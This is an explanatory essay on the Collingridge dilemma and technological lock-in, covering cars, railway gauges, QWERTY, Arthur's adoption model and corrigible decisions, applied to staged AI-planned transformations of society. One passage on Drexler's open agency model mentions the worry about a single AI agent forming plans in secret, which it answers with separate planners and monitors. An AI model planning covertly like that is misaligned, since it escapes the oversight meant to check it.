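# The Collingridge dilemma: can a stage of change be undone once people have lived through it?

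## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and why would anyone answer it with change in stages?

The Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control, is a problem in regulating technology. A technology is easy to change early on, when people do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It became a basic reference point in technology assessment, the study of what new technologies do to society, and later in the literature on "responsible innovation". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling found that the responsible innovation literature often cited the dilemma but engaged little with the reasoning behind it.

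Writers on AI now use the dilemma too. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), which discusses a book by Maas on the global governance of AI, cites Collingridge on when regulators should act. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the bad consequences only after serious harm. The paper adds that Collingridge never thought the dilemma insurmountable.

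### The argument

Collingridge started from two conditions, which Croy (1996) quotes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid the harm a technology does, people must know that it has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it in a way that avoids them. Either condition is easy enough to meet at some point in a technology's life, but it is difficult to meet both at once.

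*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a young technology as still fluid, with effects that show only once people have built it into products, spread it widely and worked it into their social and economic life. But as a technology spreads, people also come to depend on it, which makes change costly. This growth of dependence is called entrenchment. Collingridge writes in his preface, quoted in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, that the technology is by then "so much part of the whole economic and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult. The dilemma therefore combines an information problem early on, when no one can foresee the effects well enough, with a control problem later, when wide use has made change expensive. Simply waiting for better evidence doesn't resolve it, because the widespread use that eases the information problem also creates the control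 problem.

Collingridge's example was the car. According to Croy's summary, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but no one could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the effects on social life. The British parliamentary record shows that members of the House of Commons could still ask about limiting the top speed of every car in the country as an ordinary parliamentary question that summer. On 20 July, one member asked the government to consider warning manufacturers that after a certain day it would register no car capable of more than twenty miles an hour, and another, Harold Cox, asked about banning from the public highway any vehicle that could exceed fifteen on the level (Hansard 1908).

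In a House of Lords debate in Hansard (1908), a speaker described how dust from motor traffic affected cottagers on dry Sunday afternoons, their only holiday, and went through three remedies that a Royal Commission had suggested: changing the structure of the car, treating the roads and regulating speed. People could see the harm that a small number of cars was already doing, and they had remedies available. They couldn't foresee what exhaust would do once most households owned a car, or the effects of a lead additive that no one sold for use in petrol until the 1920s. Car numbers were already rising fast, with American registrations going from about 8,000 in 1900 to almost 500,000 in 1910. Today the harms of the car are well known, but changing it means changing many other things that have grown up around it.

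Croy noticed that Collingridge, though he kept using the word "dilemma", never set the argument out as one in the logician's sense, with an either/or and an unwelcome result on each side. Croy did it for him:

- Either people try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or they try to control it by reacting to consequences as they unfold.
- If they predict, the attempt fails, because early predictions are unreliable.
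- If they react, the attempt fails, because the developed technology has become rigid.
- Therefore the attempt fails, for one reason or the other.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must deny the either/or premise or one of the two conditionals. Each of these three premises has had critics.

Most efforts to answer the dilemma target its claim that prediction fails. Croy includes Bayesian decision theory among them, which assigns probabilities to outcomes and picks the action with the best expected result. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, adds several schools of technology assessment and design that try to improve foresight so that engineers can prevent harm through design. Collingridge thought such attempts would fail. He disputed the claim that reaction fails, and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can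 find and correct quickly and cheaply. Croy doubted that this would work without some ability to predict, and rejected the either/or choice because forecasts can be good to a degree, and many if not most technologies fall between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

Croy also gives a version based on time, in which a technology is either at an early stage, when no one knows what to change, or at a late one, when change is expensive, difficult and slow. The gap is easier to see in this version, which leaves out any middle period when people know enough to want a change and change is still practical. Whether a technology has such a period, and how long it lasts, is a question of fact that cannot be settled by logic, and the answer may differ between nuclear power and a phone app. Those who favour change in stages are betting that people can create a middle period.

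### Change in stages

The case for change in stages begins with the limits of foresight. Van de Poel argues that anticipation rarely removes all the unknowns and can draw attention to scenarios that are thrilling but very unlikely. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, the engineer who came up with the scenario, has since conceded that it is improbable and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserve more attention.

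Van de Poel's alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, as an experiment, and to use what emerges to correct both the technology and the way it enters society. The idea is older than Collingridge. John Dewey described policy measures as a kind of experiment. The philosopher Karl Popper later argued for "piecemeal social engineering", which replaces revolutionary change with experiments in a limited part of society and learning from error. The political scientist Charles Lindblom held that planners who know too little to plan rationally do best to "muddle through" in small steps. Van de Poel draws on this tradition to set sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment with a new technology. For example, someone must be able and willing to stop the experiment, its scale must grow deliberately, it must avoid lock-in, and the people in it must be able to withdraw.

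Popper offered small steps as an alternative to remaking society, whereas the staged proposal uses them to remake it. One motive for this appears in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill on what should follow superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. MacAskill rejects aiming for a finished utopia because earlier generations' utopias now look dreadful. But he also thinks Popper's approach is insufficient, because many huge problems will arrive together and solving the most urgent one first doesn't settle, for instance, whether to speed AI up for medicine or slow it down for safety. He recommends aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate state from which a wide variety of futures remains possible. One version is the "long reflection" that he and Toby Ord have promoted, a stable period, safe from calamity, in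 which people debate what the most flourishing society would be.

Debate may not be enough, though, if no one has ever experienced some of the outcomes. A description of an unfamiliar way of life is weak evidence of what living it is like, so the staged proposal lets people try it.

In a staged transformation, AI systems look for a path from present society towards outcomes that no one has experienced, and divide this large change into stages. A stage is a bounded step that people live through and then judge. At the end of it, they approve the next stage, stay where they are, or go back. The attraction is that people can decide about one stage at a time, based on what they have just lived through, without having to evaluate the final outcome at the start.

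No single author has proposed all of this. The planning half comes closest to Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler worries about a single powerful AI agent that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out, so he would separate these roles. Generative models produce many different plans on request, and people discard most of them. Independent systems criticise and compare the plans and help to select one. Other systems carry it out in increments, within set budgets and schedules, while separate monitors track the results and guide revisions to the plan. His examples are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug. Each has a client who knows roughly what success looks like, and the model does not require a population to live through an increment and say whether it wants more.

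In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the AI researcher davidad gives the public, or at least its representatives, a larger role. Before a plan goes into effect, stakeholders receive reports on it and on where the world is heading without it, then decide by a weighted vote or some other collective rule. The coalition behind the system could also limit the top-level plan to some number of decades, partly to avoid lock-in. However, the stakeholders would be approving a forecast, and a stage lasting decades would be very long. Davidad has since described the draft as largely outdated.

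*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sketches a chain of judgements in which each judge understands more than the one before. A person today judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours and whom they would trust to judge after that, by default a near-future version of themselves. That delegate chooses the next, and so on, until some later delegate has grown enough to hold opinions about the far future. The chain resembles the staged proposal, but its purpose is to define what an AI system should aim at. It relies on possible future selves whose histories the AI can describe, so no society has to go through the steps first.

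*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful pictures of the world after artificial general intelligence, groups viatopia and the long reflection together as "waypoint futures", which put off permanent choices and keep options open. It also finds that positive visions of all kinds tend to lack a theory of transition, meaning they describe a good future without explaining how to reach it. Change in stages is one way to fill that gap.

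### The three times

The option to go back is what separates a staged transformation from an ordinary one with a timetable, and whether the option is real depends on three durations. Time to evidence is how long it takes until people recognise a harm. Time to act is how long a decision to reverse then takes. Time to lock-in is how long it takes until reversal no longer pays, because it costs more than it is worth or has become impossible. People judge a stage too late when

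time to evidence + time to act > time to lock-in.

Croy's own example in 1996 was computer tutoring. He quotes a 1979 forecast by Patrick Suppes that by 2020, or shortly after, pupils would hold an intimate dialogue with a sophisticated computer tutor. The forecast was remarkably good about the technology, but it didn't cover how years of such tutoring would affect children or schools, which is the sort of knowledge Collingridge had in mind.

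Suppose a school district replaces classroom teaching with AI tutors as a stage it expects to be able to reverse. Evidence of harm arrives after 18 months, and the district takes another 12 months to decide to go back, which brings it to month 30. But by month 24 the teachers have found other work and the district has sold the buildings. The decision therefore comes six months too late, even if no one was careless.

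Changing the date of the review would not have saved the district. Before month 18 there is no evidence, so an honest review would find nothing wrong, but after month 12 it is too late to complete a reversal before lock-in. Shorter stages would not help by themselves either, because with a review every six months, the district would approve two further stages before the first evidence came in. A reversal could finish in time only if one of the durations changed. If the district could decide in five months, it would finish reversing in month 23, a month before lock-in. If it kept the buildings and paid some of the teachers to stay available, lock-in might not come until month 36, and the original 30-month timetable would be fast enough.

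Real cases can be far worse than this one. Van de Poel points out that engineers have learned a good deal about reactors from more than fifty years of running nuclear power stations, but very little about storing waste, which has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years. No stage that people could live through would produce that evidence. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) describes a timeline much like the three times for robots and other machines that AI controls. Deployment comes first, and visible disruption, institutional response and economic adjustment follow after a delay. The paper presents this order as possible, not universal. It gives reasons for concern about two of the durations. Developers can reuse one model across many industries, so dependence may build up sooner than it did with fixed machinery. These systems also take over tasks within jobs, which makes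 the disruption harder to see.

Changing in stages therefore avoids the Collingridge dilemma only if, at every stage, people can gather evidence and act on it before the stage is locked in. The question is whether they can do this for changes large enough to be worth staging, or whether each stage becomes fixed before the people living in it can judge it.

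## Why does a technology become hard to change once people live with it?

The school district's AI tutors became hard to remove because people expected them to stay and changed other things to fit them. Entrenchment consists largely of such changes. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, describe entrenchment as a web of dependencies between technologies that have spread together, which keeps each technology on its path. Several processes build this web, some much faster than others.

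### Interdependence

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a survey of how past choices constrain later ones, traces this width to a coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Stephenson kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gap, and a rival team competing for the Liverpool and Manchester contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches.

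The gauge is still in use, although none of the original track or rolling stock is. It has lasted because track and wheels wear out at different times. A railway that replaces its wheels must fit them to the existing track, and when the track wears out some years later, the new track must fit those wheels. The company can change gauge only by replacing everything at once, and even then its trains could no longer run onto its neighbours' lines. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and Spain has not converted because of the estimated $5 billion cost.

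Britain's small coal wagons are an example of how expensive such dependence can be. Terminals, sidings and shunting equipment had been built to suit them. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the wagons in 1915, but they stayed in use until the state took over the railways and the mines after the Second World War. According to research by Scott that Puffert summarises, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and many of them belonged to the collieries. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as a cheap way of making small deliveries, though Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries.

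### Increasing returns

Some technologies become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver minds which side of the road to use. At first drivers choose at random. Once more of them happen to use one side, that side becomes safer, and soon everyone uses it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, pointed out that a dog running into the road might decide which side everyone ends up using, and that it need not be the better one.

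The best-known version of his model appeared six years later in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Half of the adopters lean towards A and half towards B, and they come in random order. Each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it for good. Puffert gives a set of payoffs adapted from Arthur's paper, which amount to this, where *a* and *b* are the numbers who have already adopted each technology:

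- To someone who leans towards A, A pays 10 + 0.1*a* and B pays 8 + 0.1*b*.
- To someone who leans towards B, A pays 8 + 0.1*a* and B pays 10 + 0.1*b*.

A person who leans towards B will therefore choose A once 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, which happens when A is more than 20 adopters ahead. Until one side has such a lead, all adopters follow their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. On average it takes 441 arrivals (21 squared) for either technology to get 21 ahead. One possible run looks like this:

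| Adopters so far | Chose A | Chose B | A pays the next B-leaning person | B pays the same person | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 100 | 54 | 46 | 13.4 | 14.6 | B |
| 250 | 132 | 118 | 21.2 | 21.8 | B |
| 401 | 211 | 190 | 29.1 | 29.0 | A |
| 1,401 | 1,211 | 190 | 129.1 | 29.0 | A |

After the 401st adopter, everyone chooses A, even though A has only 53 percent of the market at that point and the technologies themselves have not changed. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would have kept the next B-leaning person with B, but a thousand adopters later the subsidy would have to exceed 100. This is why Arthur thought small taxes and subsidies stop working after lock-in. The result depends on payoffs that keep rising. Arthur noted that both technologies can survive if the gains from wider use level off.

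Neither technology in this run is better for everyone, so the outcome may do little harm. Arthur also considered a case in which the outcome is harmful. All adopters are alike, A gives each a benefit of 10 + 0.1*a*, and B gives 4 + 0.3*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. The first person chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. That makes A more attractive to the second person, and B never gets a user. The 91st adopter gets a benefit of 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if the first 90 had chosen it.

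Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, replied that someone would see the profit in preventing this. A company that owned B could pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. With Arthur's numbers, topping up the first twenty adopters so that B matched A's 10 would cost only about 63 in total, after which B would need no further subsidy.

However, the company would have to know that B improves so much with use, and people often lack that knowledge early in a technology's life. Puffert points out that Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, took Arthur's model to apply where foresight is limited. Puffert also notes that the economic historian Paul David had already argued in 1987 that lock-in may come before anyone knows what returns the alternatives would bring. Their version of lock-in is very close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that the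 technology wins out by chance rather than by anyone's decision.

Increasing returns can also prevent people from going back one at a time. Puffert describes farmers who might replace chemical pesticides with a system that relies partly on predatory insects. Spray drifting from neighbouring fields often makes this impossible, so all the farms in an area have to change together, and persuading them can cost too much. Similarly, many people might be willing to leave a stage of change but unable to do so alone.

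### The hedging circle and the problem of scale

Collingridge found a different kind of self-reinforcement in energy planning, which he called the "hedging circle". As Genus and Stirling explain, planners err on the high side when they forecast demand, because they see error mainly as supplying too little, and they build to meet the forecast. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so demand grows as the planners expected.

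Suppose demand for electricity would have risen from 100 units to 120, but planners forecast 150 and build for it. To sell the surplus, suppliers cut prices and promote electric heating, and demand reaches 145. The forecast now looks only slightly too high. Because no one can observe that demand would otherwise have been 120, no one learns that the extra power stations were a mistake, and households with electric heating now need them. A more decentralised system, or spending on efficiency, still looks riskier. Any stage built on a forecast of what people will want can produce this error, because people adapt to what is built and their use of it then looks like proof that they wanted it.

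The size of the power stations creates a further difficulty. Collingridge identified four indicators of a technology whose scale makes it inflexible, and applied them to system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle:

- **Long lead time.** If a plant takes ten years to build, no one can learn from running it until the money is spent.
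- **Large units.** An operator with a hundred small generators can close five and see what happens. An operator with one large generator can't.
- **Capital intensity.** Most of the cost comes at the start, and stopping does not bring it back.
- **Specialised infrastructure.** Canals or transmission lines built for one scheme may have no other use.

The third indicator can make it sensible to keep an inferior technology. A plant might cost 10 a year over its life, 6 to repay construction and 4 to run it, while an alternative turns out to cost 7 a year in all. Before the plant is built, the alternative is cheaper. Afterwards the owner owes the 6 either way, so keeping the plant costs another 4 and switching costs another 7. The owner therefore keeps the old plant until it wears out. Puffert considers this the most trivial form of path dependence because it ends when the equipment does, though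 a dam could outlast most of the people who voted for it.

Large units often produce more cheaply once they are running. But Collingridge argued that they also bring a slower response and a higher "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy when a decision proves mistaken.

### Interests, experts and habits

People who earn their living from a technology have a reason to defend it, and sometimes they can change the rules in its favour. A book review published by Resilience recounts how American car companies promoted the idea of "jaywalking" and got penalties for it into city bylaws, which moved responsibility for road safety from motorists to pedestrians. Such rules also affect the evidence, because a road death looks less like a harm of the car when the law blames the pedestrian. Nineteenth-century regulations protected colliery owners from opportunistic railways by requiring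 the railways either to carry the old coal wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. By the early twentieth century, the wagons were obsolete and the regulations still protected them.

Experts can make a technology harder to change. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge thought scientific experts too optimistic, too technical in outlook, and too close to the large organisations and governments that commission their work. A few experts may dominate a field, as one authority on lead did in the 1930s, when his findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Competition doesn't necessarily bring in new ideas either, because firms or countries may all race to improve the same design and neglect the alternatives. *Momentum*, a page on technology studies from Simon Fraser University, describes a similar narrowing inside organisations, whose culture forms around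 their early technical choices and then keeps them from exploring others. These pressures bring lock-in closer, and they can also delay both the recognition of harm and the decision to act on it.

Habits and skills entrench a technology even where no one has an interest in defending it. Typing is the standard example. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much* reports that typists did surprisingly badly when researchers asked them to name the letters on a standard keyboard. Their knowledge of the layout had apparently moved to the motor system, and a skill of this kind is hard to revise by thinking about it. In the 1950s, the US General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the federal government, had ten typists retrained on a different layout. They needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain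 their old speed.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, observed that by the 1890s manufacturers could alter a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was still expensive. Makers of rival keyboards therefore adopted QWERTY, the layout typists already knew. The practice became fixed even though the equipment was easy to change. So engineers could design a stage of change to be switched off in an afternoon, and people could still find it very hard to leave.

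### The QWERTY dispute

David used the typewriter to illustrate a broader argument. The QWERTY layout, named after its first six letters, came out of Christopher Sholes's attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop his typewriter's metal arms from jamming. At the start of 1880, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs were multiplying. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned the layout those offices had. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better mechanisms were removing the original reason for it.

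In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a keyboard layout that he claimed was faster and easier to learn. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s that found the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of typists' return to full-time work. David concluded that the market had standardised too early "on the wrong system".

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, denied that the evidence showed this. They repeated their case in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), which examines a Navy study that retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and gave 18 others more practice on QWERTY. The Navy's report compared the Dvorak group's first and last test scores, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. By itself, averaging the first four tests cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost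 half. A later researcher reported that Dvorak, who held the keyboard's patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, had run the experiment himself.

The General Services Administration's test had the opposite result. Ten typists trained on Dvorak's layout until they regained their old speed, then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill. The QWERTY group improved faster. Earle Strong, who ran the test, concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced real competition. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout.

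Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism of the Navy figures is convincing, but it doesn't settle the whole dispute. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse them of leaving out relevant facts about Strong. Puffert notes that they never addressed David's main explanation for QWERTY's success, the typing schools. He also cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives, while the studies Liebowitz and Margolis prefer found a difference of 2 to 6 percent at most. Still, Puffert accepts their claim that switching would cost more than it is worth.

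Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, doubts that the layout was an accident. Early typewriters tended to jam when two neighbouring type arms moved in quick succession. Kay counted how often this would happen when typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington. It would happen about once in 860 words with QWERTY, once in 27 with Dvorak's layout, and once in 14 with an alphabetical one. QWERTY was therefore an excellent solution to a problem that modern keyboards do not have. This refutes the claim that QWERTY was a bad design that succeeded by luck, but it is consistent with David's more modest claim that a layout can stay in use after the reason for it has gone.

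Much of the dispute was about whether markets fail. Liebowitz and Margolis allow that an early choice may persist and do no harm, or persist and turn out badly in a way no one could have foreseen. They count it as a market failure only if people knew, or could have found out, that a feasible alternative was worth more than it cost and still did not get it, and they doubt that anyone has shown a real case. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites laboratory markets run by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, in which no inferior product lasted. The coal wagons are perhaps the best candidate for such a failure, though Puffert concedes that no one has worked out whether the benefit of replacing them would have covered the cost of changing the law.

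Collingridge's dilemma concerns choices that turn out badly in ways no one could have known, so it can arise without a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis agree that such choices are common. They don't call them inefficient, because no one could have done better with the knowledge of the time. That may be a fair judgment of markets, but people who discover the harm afterwards still have to live with it or pay to remove it.

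The dispute does show that a technology's persistence is not proof of harmful lock-in. Nearly everyone would still use QWERTY if it were as good as its rivals, or if it were slightly worse but retraining cost too much. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the benefit of the alternative and the cost of switching separately, as Strong tried to do. A vote at the end of a stage has the same weakness. People may choose to stay because they like how they live now or because going back has become too expensive, and the result would be the same.

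### Months or decades

Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, so the time to lock-in has to be estimated from individual cases. Habits and skills are among the fastest causes of lock-in. If it takes a typist more than 100 hours to replace one skill with another, a few months of daily use can be enough to make going back unpleasant. Contracts, jobs and investments can also give people an interest in a new arrangement within months, although getting that interest written into law may take years. Once it is in law, it can last for generations, as it did for the owners of the coal wagons.

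Increasing returns build up faster when people adopt a technology faster. Arthur's model measures progress by the number of adopters, so 441 adoptions might take an afternoon for a phone app and many years for a locomotive. QWERTY took about fifteen years to go from some 5,000 machines to an emerging standard. An early lead can also disappear quickly while the market is young. Sony had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling rival VHS recorders with a longer recording time, and within months VHS was outselling Sony's Betamax.

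The hedging circle needs at least one round of forecasting and building, which takes years for power stations. Interdependence usually takes longest to develop, because other people have to build their own systems around the first one. North America had six railway gauges in widespread use by the 1870s, four decades after Stephenson's line opened, and still settled on one. Countries whose separate networks grew large before anyone saw the value of joining them have had to deal with mixed gauges for more than a century.

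Habits, jobs and perhaps increasing returns would therefore make a stage that lasts a year or two harder to undo, well before other industries had rebuilt themselves around it. Large construction is the exception. Its effects last for decades, but the commitment comes at the beginning, so a stage that depends on a new dam or city may be locked in before anyone has lived through it.

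## What way out did Collingridge propose, and does it work?

Collingridge held that society ought to avoid decisions that it can't take in small steps, so he would have advised against most dams and new cities. Genus and Stirling stress that he meant this for ordinary politics as well as for engineering. He based this advice on a distinction between risk and ignorance. Under risk, people can list what might happen and put a probability on each outcome, while under ignorance the list is incomplete. No one in 1908 could have put a probability on the damage from leaded petrol, because no one had thought of it as a possible outcome. Collingridge thought that every new technology leaves people in this kind of ignorance, so he gave up on better forecasting and asked what makes a mistake easy to correct.

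### Decisions that people can correct

Collingridge called a decision corrigible if people can find and fix its mistakes quickly and cheaply, and if those mistakes do little damage in the meantime. (AI safety researchers now use the same word for AI systems that accept correction, which is a different idea.)

Collingridge described three properties. A system is controllable if it responds soon after someone corrects it and loses little performance in the meantime. A decision is flexible if it leaves many alternatives open. A choice is insensitive to error if getting it wrong, including the time spent discovering and fixing the mistake, leaves people little worse off than getting it right. Croy quotes a passage in which Collingridge treats corrigibility, controllability and flexibility as equivalent. Genus and Stirling see a difference, because they take controllability to cover whether the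 wider public can redirect a technology as well as whether someone can repair a particular fault.

These properties depend on four quantities: the cost of monitoring, the cost of the error while it lasts, the time it takes to correct the error, and the control cost, or cost of the remedy. Collingridge used "monitoring" to mean continuous "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error".

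Suppose a country wants 1,000 megawatts of new generating capacity. It can build one large plant over ten years for £2,000 million, or twenty small units, two a year, for £125 million each. Both designs burn a new fuel. After the first two years of operation, doctors notice that the fumes make people nearby ill. The illness costs £5 million a year for every 50 megawatts running. A filter solves the problem. Fitting filters to all the small units already running takes a year and costs £40 million per unit, while later units can include a filter at no extra cost. Refitting the large plant takes four years and costs £900 million.

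| £ million | Twenty small units | One large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Monitoring | 120 | 20 |
| **Total if the fuel is harmless** | **2,620** | **2,020** |
| Doctors discover the harm | end of year 3 | end of year 12 |
| The harm stops | end of year 4 | end of year 16 |
| Cost of the illness by then | 60 | 600 |
| Cost of the remedy | 240 | 900 |
| **Total if the fuel is harmful** | **2,920** | **3,520** |

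The mistake adds about 11 percent to the cost of the small programme and about 74 percent to the cost of the large one, so the small programme is much less sensitive to error. It is also more flexible. If the country found at the end of year 3 that it needed no more electricity, it could stop with six working units after spending £750 million. With the large plant, it would have spent about £600 million by then and have nothing running.

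Starting small limits the damage, but it can also delay the evidence of harm. The example leaves out this delay because it assumes that two small units reveal the harm as fast as a plant with ten times their combined capacity. If the fumes made only one neighbour in ten thousand ill, doctors might need many more units, or many more years, to notice.

### Popper and Lindblom

This advice rests on Popper's philosophy. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper denied that any science could foretell the course of history, and contrasted "piecemeal social engineering" with the "Utopian" kind, which rebuilds society to a blueprint. One of his reasons, according to the encyclopedia entry *piecemeal social engineering*, was that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and no one can rationally predict what people will come to know. Collingridge took a very similar view of new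 technology.

*We can work it out* (Alexander, 2024) sets out Popper's other reasons. Rebuilding a society would disrupt many lives for a long time, so the planners would need enough power to override complaints. The work would also take generations, and a later leader might abandon an earlier leader's blueprint. Above all, planners have too little experience of planning on that scale to have the factual knowledge it requires. Popper's piecemeal engineer instead looks for the most urgent evils, and needs a blueprint only for a single institution, such as unemployment insurance or arbitration courts.

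This engineer moves step by step and compares the results achieved with those expected. In a passage that Econlib's *Fine tuning policy* quotes, Popper also says reformers should avoid any change so complex that they cannot disentangle causes and effects. This limit on the size of a step does not depend on whether the step is reversible. A government that changed schools, working hours and housing in the same year might be able to reverse all three and still not know which had made people unhappy.

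Alexander noticed a gap in Popper's argument about knowledge. If planners lack knowledge because they lack experience, they might gain it by trying, for instance through a staged transformation. Alexander still thinks Popper was probably right, because the Soviet Union put enormous effort into trying and still planned badly. For example, if its plan called for 1,000 coffins in a district and only 800 people died, workers made all 1,000 anyway.

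Alexander disagrees with Popper about whether to fix one problem at a time or rebuild everything. Some problems are so intertwined that reformers have to redesign several institutions together. Alexander compares the possible ways to arrange a society to a range of hills, where a higher point is an arrangement that works better. Piecemeal reform leads up the nearest hill and gets stuck at the top, even if a higher hill lies across a valley. Econlib's example is American health care, which grew piecemeal and has serious flaws.

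A staged transformation is particularly difficult when life gets worse before it gets better. Suppose a city plans to replace its cars with trams. Residents rate life there at 5 out of 10 now, and would rate it at 4 while the streets are dug up and 8 once the trams run. If they judge the first stage by experience, they will vote to go back. They will carry on only if they trust the forecast that life will improve, but the reason for judging stages by experience was that such forecasts are unreliable.

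Collingridge's other main influence was Lindblom, who argued in 1959 for muddling through in small steps. According to Genus and Stirling, Lindblom's incrementalism also involved mutual adjustment. The people a policy is likely to affect, whom he called partisans, keep adjusting to one another as it proceeds, and this prevents some of the worst mistakes of central planning. Collingridge took up this idea, writing in 1992 that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto".

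A staged transformation with AI planners and a vote after each stage keeps Lindblom's small changes but loses much of the mutual adjustment, because people's objections count only at the vote. Giving every group a veto would restore some of that adjustment, but a group that had benefited from a stage could then block its reversal, which would lengthen the time to act.

Small steps may also be too slow. Genus and Stirling concede that climate change and similar problems call for urgent, large-scale change. They suggest that many small steps can add up to something radical, but admit that a tension remains between moving in small steps and acting urgently.

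### How much corrigibility should people buy?

In the power example, choosing the small units costs £600 million extra if the fuel is harmless and saves £600 million if it is harmful, so on average they are worth it only if the chance of harm is above one in two. If the illness were ten times as costly, a chance of about one in ten would be enough. If the fumes only smelled a little, and no one would pay for a filter, the extra money would buy almost nothing.

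Croy's main objection is that developers can't decide how much to spend on corrigibility without the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Corrigibility is expensive, as Collingridge himself said, and no developer can spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors. Choosing an amount requires some idea of how frequent and severe the errors will be. Collingridge relied on the fact that mistakes are inevitable, but they may be trivial. Croy adds that costs are hardest to measure early in a technology's development, which is when Collingridge most wanted people to pay for flexibility. In 1908 no one could have said what it would cost to monitor the air for exhaust. In an urgent case, such as the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be better.

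Ecologists have had a similar argument about monitoring. Some programmes check the results of a particular action, while others, such as breeding bird surveys, watch for change in general. Wintle (2010) reports the criticism that the benefits of this open-ended surveillance are hard to identify in advance, that it has low statistical power, and that the trends it detects don't trigger any action. But people who don't know what harm to expect need this kind of surveillance. Whether it is worth paying for depends on how likely it is to find something unexpected and how much that would matter, so the decision also requires a rough forecast.

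Croy also disputes the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is practically infinite either way. A country that builds the large plant gives up the chance to scatter generators around its villages, but it may now be able to supply an aluminium smelter. People want more good options, and they have to predict to know which options will be good. If ignorance were complete, Croy argues, people would have no reason to prefer the corrigible path and might as well choose at random.

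### Can people judge the system without forecasting its effects?

Collingridge had an answer to this objection in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), which Croy quotes. He imagined a controller who must choose one of two systems to steer through an unpredictable environment. The controller can't compare their payoffs, which depend on the environment, but can compare the systems themselves, for example by how long each takes to respond to an adjustment. Collingridge concluded that people can judge flexibility "from the system itself". Croy replied that the purpose of a technology is to bring benefits greater than its costs, and that no one can show flexibility is worth its cost without considering the environment.

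The power example partly supports Collingridge. Before anyone starts building, engineers know that the large plant will take ten years and that the small programme can stop after any pair of units, even if they don't know what will go wrong. But the cost of correcting a fault depends on the remedy. Suppose the remedy were a waste-treatment works that cost £200 million at every site, whatever the site's size. The large plant would need one. The six small units already running would need six, at a total of £1,200 million, and each later unit would need its own. The small programme would now be much more expensive to correct, although the construction times and unit sizes would be the same as before.

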